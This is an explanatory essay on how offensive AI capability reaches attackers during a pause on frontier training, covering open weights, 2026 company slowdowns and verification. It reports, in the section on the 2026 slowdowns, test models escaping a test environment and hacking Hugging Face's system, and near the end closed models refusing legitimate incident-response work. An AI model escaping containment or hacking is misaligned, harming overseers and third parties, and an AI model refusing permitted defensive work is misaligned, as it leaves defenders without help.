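# How offensive AI capability spreads to attackers during a pause on frontier development

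## What a frontier pause stops and what it leaves running

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, each on very large numbers of specialised chips. A frontier pause stops the training of models more capable than the best existing ones. One company might pause alone, several might pause together, or an agreement might bind everyone. People who call for a pause mostly fear losing control of AI systems. A pause would also affect the risk of biological attack, and it would affect computer crime because a model that helps a company find flaws in its software can help an intruder find the same flaws.

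If all frontier training stopped today, a criminal group that had already downloaded a model could keep using it against hospitals and banks, on a machine that no developer can see into. Some conclude that a pause would hold defenders back while attackers caught up. Others reply that it would limit the capabilities that attackers could catch up to and give defenders time to repair their systems. The effect of a pause depends largely on what it stops, and for whom.

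### Why nobody can recall published weights

The frontier means the most capable models in existence at a given time, released or not. A model consists of its weights, or parameters, which are the many numbers that training adjusts, stored in ordinary files. The developer of a closed model keeps those files on its own servers and lets customers use the model through an interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files, so anyone can download, run and modify them.

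A developer that controls the interface to its model can restrict or withdraw access after release. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had to split the release of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after officials found similar capabilities in it. Neither step would have worked on published weights. A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, who has no list of the copies and no means of deleting them. Removing the files from the original website slows new downloads but does not affect existing copies, and changing the licence restricts only people who comply with it.

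The same difficulty weakens the safeguards meant to prevent misuse, which include refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans. Filters, monitoring and bans work at the interface, so they don't apply to someone running a copy of an open model's files. Refusal training is part of the files, but anyone who has them can modify it. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, makes this point about guardrails and monitoring. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who opposes a ban on American firms using such models because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can avoid its safeguards in the same way. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, but this has not been established.

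A model's abilities can also improve after release. Pre-training is the long and costly first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Post-training is any further training, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Much post-training needs far less computing power than pre-training, and anyone with an open-weight model's files and some chips can do it.

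The usual measure of how much a model helps an attacker is uplift, the improvement in the attacker's results over what they could achieve without it. If a group could break into two of ten test networks unaided and five with a model's help, the uplift would be three networks. Uplift depends as much on the attacker's unaided ability as on the model. An expert may gain little from a system that greatly improves what a beginner can do, and a model well behind the frontier can still give a great deal of uplift to someone who started with no skill.

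### Four arrangements called a pause

A halt to training does not, by itself, stop anyone, including attackers, from using existing models. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, points out that if companies stopped building stronger models tomorrow, people would still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today. Arrangements described as a pause differ in whom they bind and how much other work they allow.

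A halt by a single company is the weakest kind of pause, because its rivals can keep advancing the frontier and other developers keep publishing weights. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August 2026 halt with acceleration at a competitor. Rodriguez estimates that a one-month pause today would put competitors about a month ahead, and that the gap would widen once AI systems did all the research. The company decides whether its halt covers post-training. In 2026, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, while Anthropic postponed pre-training.

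The leading companies might instead stop together. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic has proposed a mechanism for them to jointly slow or pause frontier training. Such a deal would not cover follower developers, whose best models trail the frontier and many of whom publish their weights. They could continue large training runs, post-training and open-weight releases. Open-weight models trail closed ones by a lag usually measured in months, so a long pause by the leaders might let some followers catch up and then advance the frontier themselves.

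A cap applies to every developer, so followers may train up to the ceiling but no further. Rodriguez describes a cap on the computing power a company may use to train one model, with the limit rising slowly. A ceiling fixed at today's frontier would pause the leaders while letting the rest catch up. Open-weight releases would continue below the ceiling, as would post-training, unless the rules counted its computing power towards the total. Rodriguez sees a weakness in limiting computing power, because engineers keep getting more capability out of the same amount, so the frontier can advance even if every company obeys the cap. Her example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 released a model that rivalled the best American ones and had reportedly taken a fraction of the computing power to train.

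The widest pause would halt all large training runs, by leaders and followers alike. It would prevent new open-weight models that need such a run. Developers could still release models they had finished before the halt and continue smaller rounds of post-training, unless the agreement also covered release and post-training, as some draft treaties do. Public appeals tend to be less exact. A 2025 statement by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people had signed it. The prohibition would bind every developer but still allow large runs aimed at something short of superintelligence, so in practice it resembles a very high cap on capability.

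| Arrangement | New open-weight releases | Use of existing models | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company halts | Continue | Continues | Stops only at that company, and only if it chooses |
| Leading companies halt | Continue, mainly from followers | Continues | Continues among followers; leaders' terms vary |
| Cap with room for followers | Continue up to the ceiling | Continues | Continues, unless it counts towards the ceiling |
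| Halt on all large runs | Stop where they need a new large run; finished models can still appear | Continues | Continues on a small scale, unless the text forbids it |

Some proposals make the halt conditional. Under the safety checkpoints that Rodriguez discusses, companies train freely until a model shows a dangerous capability, then stop until they can prove they have it under control. One drawback she notes is that the dangerous model already exists by the time a checkpoint stops the work, so attackers can steal it.

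### The slowdowns of 2026

No government imposed the training halts of 2026, and none of the halts bound the whole industry. They began after OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its test models had got out of a test environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of the leading developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, followed a week later. One version of the page lists 1,171 signatories, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later counted 1,324.

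The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause. They accepted that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) stressed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the AI safety writer Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to the car. The statement is about future models and does not mention weights that are already public.

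OpenAI then slowed down on its own. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability the company classes as "Critical". According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller training runs went ahead. OpenAI released Astra afterwards.

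In September, Amodei (2026) published the best-known version of the idea of pacing, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek coordination with authoritarian states. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Alongside the slowdown, he wanted measures against spread, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists as restrictions on advanced chips for China, stronger protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation (training one model on a stronger one's outputs). Sam Altman, OpenAI's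 chief executive, agreed on the need for pacing.

OpenAI halted again that month, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company restarted both reinforcement learning and "internal inference", the running of its frontier models in-house. So this halt interrupted some use of existing models, though only inside OpenAI.

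Anthropic followed on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January, and that it would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on stronger ones. UA.News (2026) notes in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* that smaller internal research continues and that the company may extend the postponement if its security work falls short. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are large and that safe development is possible.

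Both companies kept releasing frontier models while slowing development, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian report, which notes that Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November. A developer that halts training can still have finished models to release, so the capability available to customers may keep rising for some time. Because releases continued and the OpenAI pauses were so short, those pauses are poor evidence of how a long halt would affect attackers.

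Governments have decided little that would change this. The White House has agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence encourages embedded evaluators and similar steps, as Amodei notes. Neither halts training. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes federal legislation as largely stalled, though that could change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. However, President Trump opposes pacing and binding rules, and by Wiblin's count Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, short of the 67 and 290 needed to override his veto.

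Amodei has proposed letting regulators block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if they lack matching safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report a proposed Californian package with emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories, and a revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would set a minimum standard for AI laws. An emergency shutdown could work on a model that a company runs on its own servers, but it could not switch off a copy on a criminal group's machine.

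### Three levels that can move separately

The dispute over attackers and defenders depends on three quantities. The first is the frontier level, which is what the best existing model can do, whether or not anyone outside its developer may use it. The second is the level that attackers can obtain. This varies between attackers, since a state that can steal a closed model has more to work with than a fraudster who downloads an open one. The third is the level that deployed defences can withstand, which a software fix raises only when the people running the software install it.

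A frontier pause directly limits only the capability of the most advanced models, and it holds that capability only roughly constant if post-training continues. Attackers can still get closer to the frontier through new open-weight releases, further training, distillation and theft. The further behind they are when the pause begins, the longer they can keep gaining before it limits them. Defenders go without the stronger models they would otherwise have had, but they gain time to use the current ones. Amodei objected to the 2023 pause proposals on the grounds that nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Defenders would need to use at least some of that time to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed faster than attackers gain capability.

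## The case that a pause gives attackers the advantage

Some opponents of a pause doubt that defenders would win that race. They expect attackers to keep gaining while the companies that supply defenders stand still. In full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Models that can help with serious attacks are already public, and nobody can recall them.
2. Attackers will go on improving these models and passing them around, whatever the leading companies do.
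3. Defenders stay ahead only if they have better models than attackers do.
4. A pause stops the companies that supply defenders with better models, but it does not stop attackers or the follower developers whose models they use.
5. A pause therefore raises the risk of successful attacks.

Few people dispute that capable models are already public. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described an independent evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, with two closed models released one to two months earlier. Kimi was competitive on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, adds that attackers can adapt open-weight models to serve them better than closed models, whose developers watch for abuse.

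Many in the industry also accept that defenders need good models soon. According to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations wrote in August 2026 that defenders might have only months to strengthen their systems and needed the most advanced AI tools to do it. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this kind of window an "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability appearing in frontier models and becoming widely available, when everyone can see what attackers will soon be able to do. Opponents of a pause fear that the current buffer would run out and no new one would follow.

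### How its holders put it

The Washington Free Beacon's August 2026 essay *The Perils of Pausing AI* comes closest to making the whole argument. It responds to Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of Google DeepMind's chief executive, who had called for an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and to Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who wanted to outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports.

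Mallaby warned that follower developers could build automated hacking systems on open-weight models, and he hoped that negotiations with China would prevent this. The Washington Free Beacon replies that supporters of a pause are "already too late", because Chinese hackers have used such a system against Taiwanese government websites. It argues that no sane leader would give up advanced security tools when attacks are already commonplace, and it compares the Sanders plan to "unilateral disarmament".

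The comparison with disarmament is loose. A country that disarms gives up weapons it has, while a halt to training lets defenders keep the models they already use but denies them the next one. The Sanders plan would be closer to disarmament, because defenders also need computing power to run existing models. It would also restrain mainly the United States. The argument that a pause favors attackers is strongest against that kind of pause, because foreign developers who are now behind could go on to train more capable models than the American ones.

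The essay uses the nuclear record to argue against a treaty. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified, and four more countries have acquired them since. The essay credits American protection, more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with keeping most allies from building their own. But four new nuclear powers in over half a century is slow spread, and many supporters of a pause would be content to slow the spread of AI capability. A bigger problem for them is that a training run is easier to hide than a nuclear programme.

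Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher in international relations, takes up that difficulty in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (2026). He thinks the best version of a pause is a conditional slowdown that begins at agreed risk thresholds and that the few developers able to build frontier models can verify among themselves. He expects even this to fail because each state would have to slow down without knowing whether its rivals had. "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor," he writes. He says American controls on advanced chips failed to stop the Chinese manufacturer SMIC from making chips for a Huawei phone. He adds that when Anthropic's models were suspended, the company noted that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that prompted the suspension.

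Amir is writing about rivalry between states and does not claim that hackers would overtake defenders. He still favours rules on use, such as human authorisation for lethal force, which he thinks each state would benefit from keeping whatever its rivals did. His article supports the premise that a pause would not restrain followers, but it offers no evidence on whether defenders need newer models.

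People opposed a pause before this argument about attackers was made. In an online debate in 2023, one critic argued that a moratorium would backfire by confining safety research to weak models, making later progress more sudden, and pushing development underground or into countries with looser rules. The critic assumed that any realistic pause would leave some countries out, and predicted that illegal laboratories would rent hardware in those countries. The critic also expected existing models to keep getting stronger, because better chips would let them work through more ideas before answering.

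Both predictions resemble premises in today's argument, but the critic was worried about losing control of AI and about an arms race between governments. The essay did not claim that criminals or terrorists would overtake defenders. There was little reason to claim this at the time, since the models, as Amodei recalls, were not capable of significant cyberattacks.

### Overtaking defenders, or only catching up

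The claim that a pause would help attackers can mean two things. In the strong form, attackers overtake defenders during the pause and break through defences that would otherwise have held. In the weak form, defenders stay ahead but lose the further lead that new models would have given them.

Suppose attackers usually obtain a capability six months after defenders do, and frontier development pauses in January. By July defenders have lost their head start, and both sides have equally good models. For attackers to pull ahead, a developer that was behind the frontier would have to train a model beyond it, or attackers would have to get more out of the same models than defenders do.

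Whether attackers would gain more than defenders from the same models depends on the offence-defence balance, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that are slow to adopt new defences, gives a reason to expect attackers to gain more. A defender has to find every flaw, while an attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed.

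*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports a more even result from a contest in which AI agents attacked and defended the same targets under the same conditions. When a defence counted as successful only if it also kept the system available, there was no statistically significant difference between the defenders' success and the attackers' success at getting in. The paper describes this as near-parity, though the test could have missed a real difference. The contest also left out the delay real defenders face, as the paper acknowledges. A hospital may take a long time to install a fix, and an attacker with an equally good model can use the flaw in the meantime.

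To establish the strong form, its supporters would need evidence from working networks that attackers with models as good as the defenders' break into organisations that use those models for defence, and that they do so more often as the gap between the two sides closes. They would also need to show that followers can overtake the frontier once it stops advancing, or that catching up is enough to give attackers the advantage.

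In biology, a pause may favor attackers even if it only lets them match the AI that defenders have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. But if that is right, each stronger model that eventually becomes public adds to the danger, which is also a reason to stop training stronger models.

The weak form requires only that new models let defenders do useful things they could not do before. Some evidence for this comes from Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large American firms access to a frontier model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that access let defenders remove latent flaws before attackers used them. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited did not change, so the benefit was in preventing future attacks. A pause would forgo similar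 benefits from later models. The paper leaves the strong form open, because it concludes that once attackers have comparable models, which side gains the advantage depends on their relative capabilities.

### Where the reasoning can fail

If a pause also binds follower developers, the conclusion no longer holds. Attackers could still improve the models already public, but neither they nor defenders would receive stronger ones from new large training runs. Whether risk rose as attackers closed the gap to the frontier would depend on how many flaws defenders had fixed by then.

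The conclusion also fails if existing models are good enough for defence, because defenders would then mainly need to put those models to work and would lose little by waiting for the next one. Many organisations have not yet done so. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, says that most business customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a surge of serious vulnerability disclosures in October and reports of strained response teams, which suggests that people to fix flaws may be scarcer than tools to find them. If followers trained well past the frontier, though, existing models might stop being good enough, so they would suffice for longer if the pause also bound followers.

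Even if all four premises are true, it doesn't follow that a pause raises risk. The premises cover what defenders lose when training stops, but attackers lose something too, because without a pause they would also get stronger models, some months after defenders. The argument needs a further premise, that defenders gain more from each new generation of models than attackers do.

Saxe believes something close to this. He points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more chips, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. He also says defenders are already losing, which gives them a strong motive to adopt AI quickly, whereas skilled, well-funded attackers have less need for it because they can break into any organisation by traditional means. If he is right, missing a generation of models harms defenders more than attackers. But most of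 the defenders' advantages would last through a pause, which makes it harder to believe that attackers would overtake them during one.

Discussing open-weight models in a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei doubted that broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. If it does, halting the training that eventually produces stronger open-weight models would take more from attackers than from defenders.

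Saxe was arguing against limits on who may use a model, and several other warnings that support the case against a pause come from the same debate. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026), Jaya Baloo, the head of security at Aisle, recalls that American export controls on cryptography in the 1990s mainly delayed defenders, and she fears a repeat with AI. CEPA, a think tank, argues that restrictions will at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders at a disadvantage. Both warnings are about defenders who cannot get an existing tool, whereas during a frontier pause nobody would have the stronger tool unless a follower built it.

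### Could anyone verify that followers had stopped?

Opponents of a pause reply that developers behind the frontier would keep going, because nobody could check whether they had stopped. John Strand, who owns a security firm, said in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he could not see meaningful restrictions working unless governments and the major developers moved in the same direction. They were not doing so in September 2026. President Trump wanted to keep the American lead over China, and the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

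Some people who favour slowing down accept part of this reply. Amodei warns that if democracies slow by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, put that lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

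Followers might slow down even without a verified agreement, because much of their progress depends on the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. They distil American models and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. If the leaders produced less to learn from, followers would have to do more of the research themselves, with far fewer chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) also argues that an American slowdown would slow China.

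ChinaTalk concludes that limits on the resources American companies may use, such as computing power, would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. That estimate is for a slowdown in which the leaders still advance. If the leaders stopped completely, followers who caught up could pass them with even slow progress. Attackers are therefore most likely to overtake defenders if the leaders alone halt for a long time.

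If verification failed, some attackers would also benefit more than others. A state could secretly train a stronger model and use it for espionage. Most criminal groups would have to wait until someone published a stronger model's weights. A published model is hard to conceal because anyone can download and test it, but its developer could still claim to have finished training it before the pause began, and inspectors might struggle to disprove this.

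## The case that a pause gives defenders time

Supporters of a pause also expect capability to spread from the leading companies to attackers, but they place more emphasis on the order in which it spreads. A closed model usually reaches a given level first, and an open-weight model matches it after a delay called the capability lag. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Many of these models are open-weight. If the models attackers can download next summer will roughly match today's best closed models, then pausing frontier development now limits what attackers will have then.

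Suppose the best closed model can break into a small company's network but not into a well-defended bank's. Attackers will be able to break into small companies once open-weight models catch up. Without a pause, a later closed model will be able to break into the bank, and an open-weight model will follow some months later. If everyone stops training stronger models, attackers will still catch up to today's level, but no one will build a model that can break into the bank while the pause lasts.

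A pause would give defenders more time to fix the flaws that current models can find before a stronger model finds more. A model of a given ability finds only some of the flaws in a piece of software. If defenders run it on their own code and fix what it finds, an attacker who later gets an equally good model will find less to use. Defenders would never finish completely, because programmers keep writing new code with new flaws.

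Anthropic's postponed training run is a small example of a company using a delay in this way. According to UA.News, the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security, monitoring and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and it now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal, which also slows the spread of capability to attackers. However, these are the company's own claims, it isn't clear how many of the fixes depended on the delay, and few hospitals or town councils could assign 100 people to such work.

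### Why supporters want to stop early

Opponents expect a pause to fail because followers catch up quickly. Supporters see the same speed as a reason to pause sooner, because each frontier advance becomes a tool for attackers some months later and nobody can take it back.

The lag also delays a pause's effect on attackers. If an open-weight model made a disastrous attack possible, the best closed models would already be about seven months ahead of it. Even if a government halted all frontier training that day, attackers could still gain another seven months' worth of progress. To keep attackers below a dangerous level, the government would have to halt training before the frontier reached that level, and so before seeing an attack that justified it.

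Scott Alexander doubts that this danger justifies acting so early. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that campaigning for action in advance is thankless and uses up political capital, so people should do it only when it would be too late to act after the first serious incident. He thinks an AI takeover meets that test, because a hostile AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win, but that criminals hacking with open-weight models do not.

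Criminal attacks tend to provide warning, since most are limited and victims often notice them. But a warning is useful only if there is time to act on it. Governments could safely wait for an incident if the models that spread over the following seven months were only slightly more dangerous than the one that caused it, but not if progress were fast. Alexander's test is also harder to apply to biological attacks, where the first incident could be a catastrophe.

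Paul Christiano gives a reason to stop training stronger models rather than train them and hold them back. He was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until this year and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes him as warning that if companies built very powerful AI and then delayed its deployment, "there is a good chance those systems would leak or be stolen". He thinks the techniques for building them could leak too. If he is right, attackers might obtain a powerful model once it exists, even if its developer never releases it.

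This matters most for states able to steal closed models, because a pause would immediately limit what they could steal. Stronger security at the companies would also help, and Christiano wants both. In the lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that AI development should probably slow down now, until companies and governments have the security and risk management they would need to stop later, when it matters most. He mainly fears an AI takeover, which he thinks would be about as likely as not if developers built AI as fast as they could. Misuse by attackers is a secondary concern for most prominent supporters of a pause, which is partly why few of them have set out this argument in full.

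### The costs of stopping too much and too little

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding an excessive halt. She calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of regulating too little. She expects that badly designed rules would very often just slow development by accident, which she also considers a small downside. She thinks AI development, once stopped, is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, and she compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

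Part of Grace's reasoning applies well to attackers. A government can lift a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once it has been published. Her comparison of the stakes is harder to apply to hacking, where both mistakes lead to successful attacks. Pausing too much allows attacks that a stronger model would have helped defenders prevent, and pausing too little allows attacks that a stronger model makes possible. Her argument can't settle which group of attacks would be larger without evidence about attackers and defenders. Her weighting is more convincing for biological attacks, because a single one could kill a great many people and defenders can't issue a software fix.

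Wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, disputes the claim that development would restart easily. He or she argues that recent progress has depended on the momentum of investment, that investors are easily scared off, and that "a pause probably equals an AI winter", meaning a long slump in funding and progress. In that case defenders might go without stronger models for many years, a much bigger drawback than Grace allows for. But a slump might also leave follower developers with less money, and attackers would then have fewer new open-weight models to use.

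### What the case concedes

Attackers would keep every model they already have during a pause. They could use those models more often and more skilfully over time, so attacks could increase even if the models did not improve. Supporters of a pause can reply that defenders have not yet made full use of existing models either.

Proponents also concede that a pause by a few companies would not bind followers. Alexander supports a global pause but opposes urging companies to stop regardless of what their rivals do. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks this would reduce the chance of a good outcome if the race continued. Mowshowitz disagrees and thinks people helping to build something that might kill everyone should generally stop.

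Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which one leading company would stop its frontier training, move staff to safety research and products, and resume if the others did not follow. This plan would limit how far the company fell behind, but it would limit what could spread to attackers only if the other companies joined.

PauseAI US, a campaign group, wants an international treaty instead of a halt by a few firms. In Shapira's interview *holly elmore exposes ai doom enablers*, its head, Holly Elmore, also supports the US government's action against Anthropic's Fable model. A treaty that covered developers behind the frontier would address the objection that they would carry on during a pause, but not the objection about models that are already public.

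The most detailed plan for binding followers is the "hardwired pause", which more than two dozen researchers proposed in a working paper in October 2026. Chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and instead produce chips that can only run existing ones. Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, described the plan in a newspaper article, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint carried in English. They say such a pause is feasible and could last a decade or more. They cite the danger that further training poses to society and national security and do not discuss attackers, but their plan would also limit what could reach attackers.

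The researchers argue that the scale of frontier training would make it hard to hide. In *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Fithian told Nautilus that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months, and that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. The article in Mint accepts that someone might train a small model on one computer without being detected. But to go well beyond the current frontier, a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that the chips were being used for something else. The researchers also accept that cheating would become easier to hide as training became more efficient, and that countries might abandon the pause if existing chips were not thoroughly counted.

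The plan depends on the United States and China both wanting to pause. Holliday says the researchers studied only that case, and Fithian says a superpower that refused could "at least be slowed down a lot". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, participants in an earlier debate about pausing broadly agreed that governments would have to ban chip exports to countries that stayed out, but disagreed about whether a pause could work at all. Holliday thinks that political will may be the hardest part but that it could change quickly if AI-enabled attacks crippled critical infrastructure. For the reasons above, a pause that began only after such attacks would come late.

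### If followers innovate on their own

A pause limits what can spread only if followers need the leaders to advance, or if an agreement stops followers as well. The seven-month lag does not show that they need the leaders, because followers could trail by several months whether they copied everything or did all their own research with fewer chips. If they did their own research, they could keep advancing after the leaders stopped.

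ChinaTalk estimates that the lag would roughly double if Chinese developers could not follow closely. If they advanced at half their present speed after an American halt, they would need about 14 months to cover a gap that now takes them seven, and then they would pass the old frontier. This suggests that a pause would give defenders more time but would eventually stop limiting attackers.

There are signs that followers could do more than copy. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke reports that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues China is closer to AI systems that improve themselves than many in the West realise. Thorbecke also quotes Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, who said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to reach the level at which they would feel the risks that worry American companies. If AI systems did more of the research, followers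 would depend less on published American methods, though they would still need chips.

Inspectors enforcing an agreement might not detect this kind of progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes inspectors checking the code for permitted training runs for forbidden new methods. These checks cover only the chips that inspectors monitor, so they cannot rule out that researchers are developing and using better methods in a secret data centre. Better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs, which would make it easier to cheat on the hardwired pause.

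Followers would also have to publish their stronger models before most criminals could use them. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reports that about 70 per cent of the adapted models on Hugging Face start from a Chinese model, and describes open release as a geopolitical position for China. A major security incident is the only thing the podcast suggests could change Beijing's approach. China might then keep its strongest models closed, in which case ordinary criminals would gain little from them even if Chinese developers passed the old frontier.

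If followers did pass it and kept publishing, defenders could download the same open-weight models as attackers, so attackers would not necessarily have better ones. But defenders would lose the early warning that Toner calls an adaptation buffer. Each new capability would reach both sides on the same day, and defenders would still need time to install their fixes.

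## The case that access matters more than the pace of training

The arguments for and against a pause both depend on how fast the best models improve. Some companies and researchers think access to those models matters more. A stronger model doesn't help a hospital that can't obtain it, can't afford it or has nobody to run it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, applies the same reasoning to countries. If another government cuts off a country's access, that country's defenders may have nothing equivalent to the frontier models that attackers use against them. People who put access first disagree about whether to widen it, and for which models.

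### Releasing models widely

In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models.

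The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to attacks. They add that closed models are not safe by default, since intruders can breach them and outsiders can't see how they fail. With open weights, many teams can look for flaws and develop safeguards.

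The letter's main argument is compatible with a pause, though the letter does not discuss one. If every developer stopped training stronger models, defenders could still use open-weight models as good as those available to most attackers. The argument conflicts only with pauses that also forbid new open-weight releases.

An incident that month supports their view. After the break-in by OpenAI's test models, staff at Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own machines, so the analysis sent no stolen credentials outside the company. Fortune (2026) later identified the models that had refused much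 of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The law firm Mishcon de Reya concludes that when attackers face no restrictions, restricting defenders' tools does real harm and improves safety almost not at all.

Hugging Face needed a model that would not refuse the work, and an existing open-weight model was good enough. However, the attacking models were OpenAI's own, so the incident provides little evidence of what criminals do with open weights. Vetted access to a closed model could also have prevented the refusals, though it would not have removed the worry about sending credentials to another company. OpenAI offers such access. Its president, Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that earlier in 2026 the company began releasing its hacking-related capabilities only to trusted defenders.

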